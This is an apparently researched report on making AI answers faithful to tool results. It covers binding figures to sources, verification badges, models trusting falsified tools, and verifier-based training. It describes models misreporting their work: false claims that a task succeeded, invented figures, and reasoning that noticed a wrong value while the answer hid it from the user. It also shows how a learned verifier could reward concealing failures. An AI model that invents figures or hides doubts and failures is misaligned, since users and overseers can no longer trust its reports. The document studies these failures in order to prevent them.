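The general instruction cut false claims from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, every model's rate was 2% or below. The responses also became more useful, because the model could suggest a next step, such as uploading the attachment again.

The required fields resemble the status line, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test them on successful calls either. The people labeling the responses could also recognize the four fields, and the study doesn't report whether a second person would have assigned the same labels. Still, two separate studies with different models and failures found that giving a model a required place to report a failure works better than asking it in general terms to be honest or careful.

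### Letting the program draw the conclusion

However, some evidence suggests that tools make a model's conclusions more faithful to its intermediate results. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on tasks in which the model first fills in a structure and then draws a conclusion from it. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total.

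The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the total again. A model that relies on the list should change its total to match. They measured

Δ = F_before − F_both

where F_before is the share of cases in which the conclusion matched the model's original list, and F_both is the share in which it matched both before and after the change. On three of the four sets of tasks, Δ averaged between 18 and 24 percentage points. The models' conclusions often agreed with their own lists, but many didn't follow when the list changed.

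Larger models weren't always better. When the structure was a step-by-step record of a short program's variables, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, had a gap of 58 points. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the result from the program itself and ignore the edited record. Telling two smaller models to treat the structure as the most reliable source gave mixed results.

The researchers then gave eight of the models a tool that computed the total, so the models only had to pass it the list. This reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most combinations of model and task.

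The experiment tested whether the model passed on the edited list instead of its original one. It counted the tool's output as the final conclusion, so the model had no chance to ignore or replace that output, and the result doesn't show that models accept what a tool returns. The result is still useful to designers, because a system that takes the total straight from the tool removes the step at which the model could override it.

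The model must still pass the right input to the tool, and some small models didn't. Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on the chemistry task, and Falcon 3 3B had a gap of 18. A model can also have a small gap without succeeding. Without the tool, Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of zero on one set of tasks because its conclusions never matched its own structures.

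## Binding each stated figure to its source

Binding ties each figure in a written answer to the stored result it came from, so that software can check the figure or print it. A system that takes a total straight from a tool can treat every figure this way.

John Wilger helped build an assistant that answered questions about a company's data. It called the right tools but sometimes reported a percentage or total that no tool had returned, because the model had done its own arithmetic while writing. The developers added a line to the prompt telling it not to compute or invent numbers. This helped a little, and they added more rules after each new error, until the rules ran to about 200 words. The team's automated test for these rules checked only that the words were still in the prompt.

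Stricter methods change what the model writes or what software does with it. The table runs from the loosest to the strictest.

| Method | What the model writes | What happens to a figure without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The figure | The reader sees it like any other |
| Link to a source | The figure and a link | The reader sees it, perhaps beside a link that doesn't support it |
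| Reference filled in by software | The name of a data field | The reader sees it if the model typed it as ordinary text |
| Check at display time | The figure and the ID of a record | The reader sees it without a verification mark |
| Typed answer | The name of a field or formula | Software holds the answer back |

### References that software fills in

With a link, the reader has to compare the figure with the source. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method in which software copies the figure from the source instead. The model receives data in labeled fields and writes a field's name in double braces wherever a value belongs. In a basketball report, it writes `{{ visitor.city }}`, and software replaces this with "Portland". The braces can also hold a calculation, such as the sum of two quarter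 scores. Kukich's Ana also filled in phrases from data, but people had written its phrases in advance, whereas SymGen has the model write a new template for each game.

Readers can hover over a figure to see which field it came from. The researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports by hand and found that GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. These are old models, so current ones may do better. But at 99.5%, if each report had 30 references and the errors were independent, about one report in seven would contain at least one wrong reference.

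The researchers also tried adding the references afterwards, by searching the data for each value in the finished text. Only 35% to 46% of those references were right, because the same number can appear in many places in a table of basketball statistics. A validator that looks for each figure anywhere in a tool's results, like Gurram's, has a similar weakness, since it can show that 12 occurs in the data without showing that 12 is this player's number of rebounds.

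SymGen doesn't force the model to use references, so an invented figure can still appear as plain text. When a reference points to a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined" in its place and still shows the reader the rest of the answer.

### Answers with no place for a number

Wilger's team went further and took away the model's means of supplying a value. In programming, a type defines what form a piece of data may take, and software can reject anything that doesn't fit. The team's type for a claim allows only two forms:

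- a citation, which names a tool call from the current turn and a field in its result;
- a computation, which names a formula from a fixed list, such as a rate or a difference, and gives citations as its inputs.

Suppose a manager asks how late orders changed in November, and two tool calls return these results:

| Call | Month | late_orders | total_orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | November | 212 | 2,650 |
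| t2 | October | 187 | 2,493 |

In a simplified notation, the model writes:

```
In November, [cite t1.late_orders] orders were late, or
[rate t1.late_orders, t1.total_orders] of the total. That is
[delta t1.late_orders, t2.late_orders] more than in October.
```

Software then resolves each reference. It reads 212 from the first call, divides 212 by 2,650 to get 8.0%, and subtracts 187 from 212 to get 25. The manager sees:

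> In November, 212 orders were late, or 8.0% of the total. That is 25 more than in October.

If the model cites a call that never ran, such as t3, or names a formula that isn't on the list, the software withholds the answer. It returns a plain-language error message and lets the model try again, as in generate-and-test. The model never does the arithmetic, so the same inputs always give the same rate.

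The text between the references needs a check too, or the model could type "about 180" there. Software can reject any digit outside a reference, with exceptions for dates and product names. It would also need a list of number words to catch "two hundred", and a phrase like "nearly doubled" would be harder to catch.

### Proof-carrying numbers

Proof-carrying numbers, or PCN, let the model write the digits but check them just before the reader sees them. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, developed the protocol at the World Bank, whose statistics supply the main example. A tool returns each figure as a claim record with seven parts:

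| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim ID | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | Philippines |
| Time | 2024 |
| Reference value | 5.7 |
| Unit | % |
| Metadata | Version of the dataset |

When the model uses the figure, it must wrap it in a token that carries the record's ID:

```
The economy grew by <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2024.
```

The verifier finds the record by its ID and compares the two values. Let v be the number in the token, converted to the record's unit, and r the reference value. There are four matching rules:

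| Rule | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = r | "5.7" for a record of 5.7 |
| Rounded | v and r are equal after rounding both to d decimal places | "6" for 5.7, with d = 0 |
| Alias | v · s = r, where s is an approved scale such as 1,000 | "5.7K" for 5,700 |
| Tolerance | v is within δ of r, or within a share ρ of r if that is wider, and the token includes a word such as "about" | "about 6" for 5.7, with δ = 0.3 |

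A policy states which rules apply, and a number passes if it meets any of them. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

The rounding rule is too loose. With d = 0, it would mark "6.4" as verified against a record of 5.7, because both round to 6. Any figure from 5.5 to just under 6.5 would pass. Rounding only the record fixes this, because the rule becomes v = round(r), which accepts 6 and rejects 6.4.

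Exact matching can be too strict. In Solatorio's sample application, the stored value was 5.69201612823412 and the model wrote 5.69, so the exact rule produced a warning. Readers who often see warnings about ordinary rounding may learn to ignore them. The corrected rounding rule with d = 2 would accept 5.69.

The verifier runs in the display layer, the software that puts the answer on the screen. If a number passes, the verifier adds a badge and details of the number's source. If it fails, the verifier adds a warning. A number without a token gets no mark. Only the display software can add a badge, so the model can't create one by writing "verified" or a tick beside a number. The software should still remove ticks typed by the model, since a reader could mistake one for a badge.

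Solatorio proves several properties of this arrangement:

- **Soundness:** every number marked as verified matches a record under the policy.
- **Completeness for tagged numbers:** if a token refers to an existing record and its number passes, the number gets the mark.
- **Failing closed:** a number with no token, an unknown ID or a failed match never gets the mark.
- **Monotonicity:** a stricter policy can remove marks but never add one.

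The proofs are short because the code adds a badge only after a match succeeds, so the properties hold by construction. Soundness here means agreement with the record. If the World Bank had recorded 5.2 by mistake, PCN would mark "5.2" as verified and put a warning on the true figure.

Each check takes almost no time because it is a lookup and a comparison. Data providers can also sign their records cryptographically, which lets the verifier detect later tampering.

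PCN prevents an unsourced figure from getting a badge, but not from appearing. That suits an analyst who wants to see provisional figures. For a drug dose, it is safer to withhold the answer, as Wilger's system does.

### What binding misses

A reference can point to the wrong field. In the late-orders answer, the model could cite `total_orders` instead of `late_orders`, and the software would print that 2,650 orders were late. PCN has the same problem because its rules compare only values. "Unemployment in the Philippines was 5.7%" would get a badge if the token carried the ID of the growth record.

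The right field can also hold a number computed from the wrong definition, such as a count of overdue orders that includes cancelled ones. The remedy is a single shared definition, as in a semantic layer. Wilger's team did this by writing one function that both the tool and the formulas use.

A sentence can be false even when the number in it is accurately reported. Wilger gives the example of a message that says everything is on track and cites a real 0 that came from a tool error. In a milder case from Solatorio's sample application, the model writes that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%. The record doesn't identify the figure as a projection, and a badge on the number would not show whether "projected" is correct.

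PCN also depends on the model to tag its figures. Solatorio writes that early experiments gave "reasonable recall" but reports no numbers. Unlike Wilger's formulas, PCN doesn't yet cover figures derived from several records, such as ratios.

Many claims are made in words rather than numbers. In the late-orders answer, the model wrote the word "more", so if November's count had been 180, the software would have printed "−7 more than in October". Piscitelli, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, bind such words to data too. Their tool replaces a word like "growing" with a small query that compares two values and prints "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging", so the word updates when the data changes.

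Writing the query is the hard part. GPT-4o wrote a correct query 74.9% of the time when given the phrase that the query should produce, and 57.1% of the time without it. It got 97% of highest and lowest values right but failed on every ranking. Phrases such as "significantly better" are even harder, because people disagree about what words like "significantly" mean.

Piscitelli and colleagues also exposed wrong references by changing the data and running queries again. One query was meant to fetch the running time of a model called LSTM but read the row for LSTM2, and it returned the expected value until the data changed. At least one query failed a test of this kind in 121 of 300 runs. Designers of typed answers could use the same test by giving every field a different value and checking whether the right one appears in the text.

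For claims from documents, the forum post *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* proposes that the model answer with an exact quotation and that a simple program check it against the source. The reader can then open the full document at that passage. The program would catch invented wording, but not a quotation that misleads out of context. The post also acknowledges that most requests call for explanation or synthesis that no single quotation can supply.

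### Whether marks help readers

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people to check basketball reports against a table of statistics. Some reports contained an error, made by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point percentage.

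People took 1.98 minutes per report with SymGen's references and 2.50 without them. They were also slightly more confident with the references (4.63 against 4.44 out of 5), but no better at finding the errors. This is disappointing because the errors were references to the wrong field, which the hover text exposed. However, people saw only about 60 faulty reports with references, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) acknowledges that a person checking the text may not notice an incorrect variable.

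Readers can respond strongly to marks that are always right. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 people rated short texts from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Without marks, true texts scored 5.78 and fabricated ones 6.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a panel beside the text showed how many claims had been verified, such as "5/5", true texts scored 8.08 and fabricated ones 3.93.

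The researchers had set those marks by hand to match the truth. They also built a program to score the evidence for an answer and tested it on 200 answers from a model. Given one true and one false answer, the program would rate the false one as less well supported only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They didn't test how readers respond to wrong marks, but other studies suggest that readers would often believe them.

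In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. A sign of high confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, about as much as being right did.

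In interviews for the same study, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A "verified" badge encourages this assumption even more directly, and a reader may think it covers the whole sentence rather than just the number.

Links have a similar effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found in an experiment with 4,927 Americans that reference links raised trust in AI search results, and that broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Even citations the researchers picked at random raised trust, though less than relevant ones. People checked the citations in only 9.8% of the answers that included them. *Beliefs and Misconceptions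 around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that users treat a citation as a quick sign of truth rather than a reason to look closer.

More detailed marks can make readers trust a model less without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an answer into claims and shows which ones the source papers support. When 26 NASA researchers edited text written by a model, their trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with this interface and 4.22 with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of the model's text. They also found the interface harder to use, and the time limit may have discouraged them from making more edits.

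None of these studies tested PCN's badges, so the badges' effect on readers is unknown. The evidence favors a label showing what the software checked over a bare "verified". For example, the display could print "late orders, November 2026, from the orders database" beside the 212. A manager who had asked about cancelled orders could then see the mismatch without opening anything.

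## When the trusted program is wrong

Binding ensures that a figure in the answer matches the figure in the tool's result. Suppose 212 orders were late in November, but a faulty query counts each order once for every parcel in it and returns 371. The software then prints 371, and a model that can only name a data field cannot flag the error.

When programs establish the facts, a rule against replacing a tool's values prevents the model from overwriting correct figures, but also from correcting false ones.

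### Kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A query counts parcels instead of orders | A test database with a known count |
| Stale data | A cache returns the figure from 20 November | The time of the last update |
| Approximation presented as exact | A forecasting program predicts 230 late orders, and the tool returns "230" | The program's error in past months |
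| Check that tests a proxy | A verifier accepts any reply that contains a number and a date | Wrong replies that contain both |
| Faulty program written by the model | A query includes cancelled orders | A second query based on the company's own definition |

A program without bugs can still give misleading results. The cache and the forecasting program may both work as intended and still return something other than November's count.

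Any of these faults can occur without an error message, and models respond to faults less often when there is no message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares, and introduced one fault per run. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters returned an error. A fourth kind of fault returned a false value in the normal format, such as a number shifted by 20–60%. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a false value.

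The models also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked correctly, so a model's objection is weak evidence that a result is false. At these rates, if 5% of a tool's results were false, only about one objection in ten would concern a false result.

The false values hardly affected whether the bookings and trades ended up correct. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the model only reads changes its report but not its actions. A test that checks only the final bookings would therefore miss the fault, while a user who reads the report would get a false figure.

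### Testing 14 models with false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and falsified what the tools returned.

- For web search, they used 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer. If the question was who is Germany's chancellor, this could be a plausible name (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor), the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
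- The second tool was a sub-agent, here a language model that summarizes documents on request. In some summaries, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one. In others, they kept every claim and added a false one.
- For the code executor, they used 300 arithmetic problems with one operation each. Software multiplied every number in the program's output by a factor that stayed the same for that problem.

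If the correct output was o, the executor returned

±o · r or ±o / r, where r = 1 + p/100

p ranged from 1 to 100 for moderate errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. With p = 10, for example, the result given for 48 × 12 was 633.6 or 523.6 instead of 576, or the negative of one of these. The researchers drew p so that about half the moderate errors changed the size of the result by 10% or less. Half of the outputs had the wrong sign.

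The adoption rate is how often a model gave the false result as its answer. The override rate is the same share among only the items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table shows averages for plausible false answers, replaced claims and moderate arithmetic errors.

| Tool | Correct without the tool (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
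|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Less plausible results misled the models less often. In search, the models adopted 36.9% of the invented answers but 12.6% of the unrelated ones. They still adopted 24.5% of the large arithmetic errors.

Deferring to a search engine is often reasonable, because a model's training data may be months old. The rewritten pages also no longer contained the right answer. Deferring on arithmetic is better evidence of overreliance, because the models could solve most of the problems themselves.

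The arithmetic average of 35.5% combines two different rates. Models adopted 14.7% of the moderate errors with the wrong sign, but 56.3% of those with the right sign. Many real bugs, such as counting parcels instead of orders, don't change the sign, so the higher rate may be a better estimate of how often models adopt them.

A model could be good at arithmetic and still accept the tool's wrong answers. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B each solved 93–94% of the problems unaided, but their override rates were 60.2%, 7.1% and 4.7%, respectively. Six of the models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but only 1.8% of the time when the same number was in the user's message. The tool prompt told them to use the tool to solve the problem, which may explain part of the difference.

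Yang and colleagues also tested four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 90 search questions. The models' override rates were 33–40%, with wide margins of error. The study didn't test these models on arithmetic, and newer models may do better on both tasks.

### Doubts that don't reach the reader

Some models repeated the false results despite signs in their reasoning that the results were wrong. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B adopted a moderate arithmetic error in 355 runs. Its final reasoning contained the correct value in 259 of them, but none of the 355 answers warned the user.

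Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its search cases, the rate was 1.5%.

Most models also called the code executor more often when its results were false. But the error factor was fixed for each problem, so running the same code again returned the same false number. The repeated result could look like confirmation, although it added no evidence.

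### Obeying a correct tool and resisting a false one

Telling models to distrust tools would cause other errors. Xu and colleagues found that models working on math problems often ignored correct results from code they had written. Telling them to be skeptical could make this worse.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a tool's results affect a model's performance, keeping the prompt and the available actions the same and changing only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing useful. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 83% of school mathematics problems when its calculator returned correct results, 52% when it returned none and 14% when it returned false ones.

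If a calculator gives correct results on a share c of problems and false ones on the rest, it is worth having when

83c + 14(1 − c) > 52

This requires c to be above 55%. The same calculation for their search questions gives a threshold of 44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for GPT-4o. The two models scored almost equally badly with misleading results, but GPT-4o did much better without any, so misleading results lowered its score more.

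These thresholds apply if a faulty tool misleads the model throughout the task. When only the early search results were misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it scored with correct results.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested whether a model follows a tool only when the tool is likely to be right. They used an approximate tool, a neural network that predicts a research paper's field from its text and citations. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network's prediction at least 97.6% of the time, although the network was right in only 30–71% of cases, depending on the type of paper. The model could also check a score for spotting the network's likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made a single call and read only the prediction.

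Following the network was still better than ignoring it, because without tools the model was right in only 16–42% of cases. The researchers then tried simple rules for choosing between the network's answer and a lookup of the fields of neighboring papers. The rules helped with some papers and hurt with others, with no clear overall gain. How to decide case by case when to trust an approximate tool remains unsolved.

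### Which instructions and labels helped

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions, added to the prompt, on six models. "Compare" was an instruction to compare the result with what the model already knew, "verify" was to make one different kind of check when something conflicted, and "disclose" was to report the conflict. Each cell in the table gives accuracy when the results were correct, then the adoption rate when they were false.

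| Tool | No addition (%) | Compare (%) | Verify (%) | Disclose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

When search results were correct, the "compare" instruction lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. On the questions that allow a direct comparison, it reduced adoption of false results by 5.3 points. Even if the model answered correctly every time it avoided a false result, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of searches returned false information. "Verify" is the better default because it reduced adoption of false results without a clear loss of accuracy.

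The test made it hard for the "verify" instruction to help, because the researchers also falsified follow-up searches and calculations. A model with access to an independent source might do better. A vaguer instruction may have no effect. When Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to briefly check each result, they noticed false values about as often as before (59.6% versus 60.6%).

Reliability labels had a small effect. When each search result was labeled "low" reliability and the prompt told models to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% when the label was "high". Further training and direct changes to the models' internal activations gave limited or inconsistent gains. Since a model may use a result despite a warning label, software should withhold results that are too unreliable to use.

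### Checking results before the model reads them

Kraishan recommends validating each value before it enters the model's context, most simply by checking that it falls within a plausible range. *Tools Fail* (2024) notes that a person who multiplies 120 by 131 expects a result of around 10,000 that ends in zero, and can reject many wrong outputs without knowing the exact answer. Software can apply similar rules to a count of late orders, rejecting it if it is negative or exceeds the total number of orders, and flagging it for review if it is three times last month's. But a range wide enough for normal variation would accept a count of 233 when the correct count is 212.

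A second, independent computation can catch such small errors. For example, the system could count late orders once from the orders table and once from the carriers' delivery records. If each count is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time. If both counts come from the same faulty table, the second adds almost no protection. When the counts differ, the system still has to find out which one is right.

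Testing a tool on questions with known answers can reveal a fault before it affects a real question. In the arithmetic experiment, asking the executor to print the number 1 would have exposed the fault, because the output would have been the error factor itself. For a database, a designer can keep a small table with a hand-checked count and run the query on it after every change. These tests find only the faults that the chosen cases trigger, and a test table won't show that the live data is out of date.

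The remaining defense is a rule for reporting disagreement. A typed answer could give the model a way to dispute a figure without replacing it, by naming the disputed field and the reason. Suppose the database returns 3,100 late orders and 2,650 orders in total. The manager would then see:

> The database returned 3,100 late orders out of 2,650 orders in total. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so no late-order rate is available.

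Models often flag correct results as wrong, so when a model flags a result, the system should first run the second computation. If the two figures match, the system can print the original as usual. If they differ, it should show the reader both figures and their sources.

### Verifiers that a model writes

Checks like these take time to write, so designers may want a model to write them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, describe a system that learns a verifier from examples of a model's outputs, each labeled right or wrong. The verifier is a small set of Python functions, and in most cases it accepts an output only if every function returns true. The system builds it like this:

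1. A language model reads some of the examples and proposes several sets of functions.
2. Software runs each set on all the examples and compares its verdicts with the labels.
3. The system picks the most promising set. A language model acting as a critic looks at up to ten wrong outputs that the set accepted and ten right ones that it rejected, and explains what went wrong.
4. Another call to the model uses this criticism to write up to three revised sets.
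5. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set whose verdicts best match the labels, preferring fewer functions if there is a tie.

In step 3, "most promising" means the highest value of

F1 + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β · m + γ · s

F1 measures how well the verdicts match the labels. T is the number of revisions so far, t is how many times the system has revised this set, and m is the number of functions in the set. The value of s is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The square root favors sets that the system has rarely revised, and α, β and γ control the weight of each term.

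The largest gain was on a benchmark of multi-step function calls, such as travel bookings, where the F1 of GPT-5.4's checks rose from 30.1 for the first set to 85.1 for the final set. When GPT-4.1 could call the final sets of checks on its drafts, its accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on three other benchmarks. Many IFBench instructions require a certain number of words or paragraphs, which a Python function can check directly.

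These figures probably overstate how well the verifiers would work on new outputs. The researchers tried different values of α, β and γ and reported the best run on the same labeled examples that had guided the search. When they applied the verifiers to another model's outputs, many still improved on their first versions, but the one with the 55-point gain scored 49.7 both before and after the search.

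Some of the printed functions also test a proxy. One function for programming problems searches the code for words such as "maybe" and "probably". The verifier for competition mathematics needs a reference answer, so it can't judge a problem whose answer nobody knows.

One function in the verifier for function calls rejects any reply that contains "unable to find" or "technical issue". If no matching flight exists, an assistant that honestly said it was "unable to find" one would fail this check, while one that invented a flight could pass. A model that revised its drafts until they passed would learn to hide failures from the user.

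A learned verifier therefore needs its own test on new examples, including outputs from other models and wrong answers written to pass it. Even if it accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its true false-acceptance rate could be about 1%. By the earlier formula, that rate would make a third of the accepted answers wrong when only one proposal in 50 is right. The designer should also read the functions. They are ordinary Python, so a person can find and delete the rule against "unable to find".

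## Training on the program's verdicts instead of calling it

The systems described so far run a program each time they answer a question. A developer can instead run the program while training the model, so that the model needs it less afterwards. For example, a chess engine can label millions of positions with the best move, and a model trained on those labels can suggest moves without an engine.

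In supervised fine-tuning, the program works out the right answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program's verdict on each one is the reward. RLVR needs only a program that can check answers, such as a set of tests for a piece of code, whereas fine-tuning needs one that can find them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

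### One training step

A common form of RLVR compares several answers to the same question. Answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The training software then computes the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation cover the rewards for all the answers to that question, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

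Suppose that in a chess puzzle, Black can give checkmate by moving the rook from d8 to d1. A training step could go like this:

1. The model answers four times: d8d1, f3e2, d8d2 and e3e2.
2. The verifier compares each move with the engine's and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.
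4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

If all four answers were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so RLVR works only on tasks that the model can sometimes do already. If the verifier also accepted f3e2 by mistake, the two accepted answers would each have an advantage of 1, and the step would reinforce the wrong move as strongly as the right one.

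### The case for training

A model that has learned to do a tool's work itself answers faster, and there is no tool to install or to fail at run time. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images. The model started with tools that read text, locate objects and extract data from charts. As training went on, the software withheld the tools increasingly often, and the model had to write out what the tool would have returned. The software still ran the tool but hid the output from the model, and rewarded the model for matching that output and for getting the final answer right. On 13 benchmarks, the model did better without tools than most models that used them, and it ran 3.6 times as fast as a system that called them.

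The gains may also extend beyond the tasks the verifier checked. The small models that Chen and colleagues trained only to judge solutions also became better at solving problems. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model trained inside a fixed draft-and-verify procedure. On a legal benchmark, the model learned to compare possible charges by itself. Adding the procedure back made it worse, because the cases the procedure retrieved often pointed to obvious but incorrect charges. The paper predicts that developers will gradually remove such outside components as models improve.

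On this view, calling programs is a temporary need. Models' Olympiad results without a proof checker fit this view, and so does an experiment in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026). On modular arithmetic, a model trained to reason at greater length matched and then overtook a model that reasoned briefly but had a verifier to guide its search. But in other settings, training failed to reproduce an outside procedure's results, whatever the amount or mix of training data. The paper suggests that whether training succeeds depends on the model's size, how many reasoning steps it can take and how complex the procedure is.

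In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) argues that exact computation should happen inside the model. Percepta built an interpreter into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer then ran programs for millions of steps without an outside tool. However, Percepta generated the weights with compilation software, so the demonstration doesn't show that a model can learn exact computation from a verifier's verdicts.

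### What training can't put into the model

Cui, Dong and colleagues also tested what a model absorbs from ordinary training with tools. They took questions that the model got right only with a tool's help and sorted them by whether the shrunken image that reached the model still contained the necessary detail. When it did, the model could solve up to 19% of the questions unaided after training with tools but not after training without them. When the detail was gone, the figure stayed at about 2%, which is no more than noise. Giving the model a sharper image made these questions nearly as learnable as the others.

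Training on a program's verdicts can teach a model to do the program's computation, but it can't replace information missing from the model's input. However much it is trained, a model can't work out how many orders were late in November unless it is given the order records. Training is also a poor way to teach facts that change. If a company redefines "overdue", someone can edit the database query in a minute, but a model that learned the old definition has to be retrained.

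### How C1-4B learned chess

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, combined fine-tuning with RLVR. Their model, C1-4B, has 4 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a move. Earlier attempts to use RLVR for chess had brought little improvement, which they attribute to models solving too few puzzles for the reward to reinforce. They therefore began with explanations based on an engine's analysis:

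1. Stockfish finds the best line for a puzzle.
2. Gemini 3 Flash receives this line and hints such as the puzzle's motif. It writes 4 to 10 sentences of reasoning as if it were discovering the solution.
3. A small Qwen3 model trains on about 39,000 of these explanations.
4. RLVR continues the training on about 40,000 other puzzles. The reward is 1 if the final move matches Stockfish's and 0 if not.

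On 900 test puzzles, the model's accuracy rose from near zero to 40.9% after fine-tuning and 48.1% after RLVR. Its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 40.8% by itself and used 6,418 tokens per puzzle, compared with the trained model's 178. GPT-5 scored 76.7%. Tang, Wen and colleagues propose the same method for any field where a strong specialized program exists but written reasoning is scarce, such as circuit design.

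On the 100 hardest puzzles, however, accuracy fell from 26% to 22% after RLVR. The researchers suspect that the explanations of hard puzzles were unreliable, though a difference of four puzzles could be chance. The reward also covered only the move, so a false explanation that ended in the right move received full reward, and readers have no independent check on C1-4B's explanations.

### KinGPT

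Ethan Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, questioned whether high puzzle scores show any understanding of chess. The study, from May 2026, introduces KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters that trained on pairs of a position and its best move. It outputs a move and can't do anything else. There are three versions:

- Woodpecker trained on 13.3 million positions from puzzles.
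- Beaver trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself.
- Chimera trained on both sets.

The main test used 300 puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves, which gave 600 positions to solve. Tang removed the test positions from the training puzzles. The comparison included ChessGPT, a version of RedPajama 3B trained further on chess games, puzzles and websites. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of positions with a best move, then the percentage with a legal move. With ten attempts or the verifier loop, a position counts as a success if at least one of the ten tries succeeds.

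| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Verifier loop, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 84.6 / 99.5 | – | – |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 81.7 / 98.5 | – | – |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 2.2 / 28.3 | – | – |
| ChessGPT-Base | 27.9 / 83.7 | 58.7 / 99.5 | 33.8 / 98.3 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 21.3 / 76.3 | 38.0 / 94.8 | 29.6 / 97.3 |
| RedPajama 3B | 1.2 / 19.3 | 2.0 / 50.8 | 21.2 / 95.3 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.7 / 5.5 | 3.8 / 51.5 | 12.1 / 81.3 |

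KinGPT-Chimera found three times as many best moves as ChessGPT-Base, a model over 100 times its size. It also scored 70.3% on puzzles from 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B on the same themes. But the two models were tested on different puzzles because C1-4B's weren't public, and KinGPT had trained on more than 160 times as many positions as C1-4B.

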